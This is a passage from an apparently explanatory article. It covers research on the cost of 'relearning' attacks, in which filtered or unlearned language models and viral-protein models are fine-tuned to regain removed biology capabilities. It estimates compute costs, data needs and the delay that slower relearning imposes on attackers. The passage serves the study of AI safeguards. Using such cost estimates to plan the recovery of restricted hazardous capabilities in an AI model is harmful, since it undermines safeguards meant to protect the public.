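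At one billion weights, the filtered model needed about 100,000 tokens, and the model with the extra steps needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many. At 113 million weights, the model with the extra steps needed only three times as many as the filtered model. The extra steps did some damage to the model's knowledge of biology but little to its general knowledge.

A factor of 20 matters little if the original cost is tiny. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six calculations per weight per token. By that rule, and at the efficiency Maiwald and colleagues assume, the attack on the billion-weight model would take about 40 seconds on an H100 processor instead of about two, and would still cost less than five cents. If relearning originally cost a million dollars, the same factor would raise the cost to $20 million, which is beyond the seven-figure budget that OpenAI assumed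 for attackers on gpt-oss.

Larger models may be more expensive to attack. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences, then fine-tuned the models on the missing proteins. Restoring the ability to predict those sequences cost roughly $15 in computing for a model with 650 million weights and $47 to $79 for one with three billion. They think the cost could become an obstacle for much larger models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) similarly reports that filtered language models fall further behind on the removed subject as training compute grows. It's less clear whether relearning also requires more data relative to the original training. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed a larger share of their training tokens to recover, which contradicts an earlier finding for language models.

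Multiplying the amount of data needed for relearning may be more useful than multiplying the computing power needed, if the data is hard to get. Needing 20 times as many unpublished laboratory results could stop an attacker who has plenty of computing power. An attacker could easily get more viral protein sequences, though, because most are public.

Slow relearning also helps when nobody is trying to attack the model. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents could weaken a safeguard by accident, and even a modest increase in the training needed to relearn the restricted capability might prevent that. Against a deliberate attacker, the main benefit may be delay. If the cost of a given amount of training halved every year, making relearning take 20 times as much training would delay the attacker by a little over four years.
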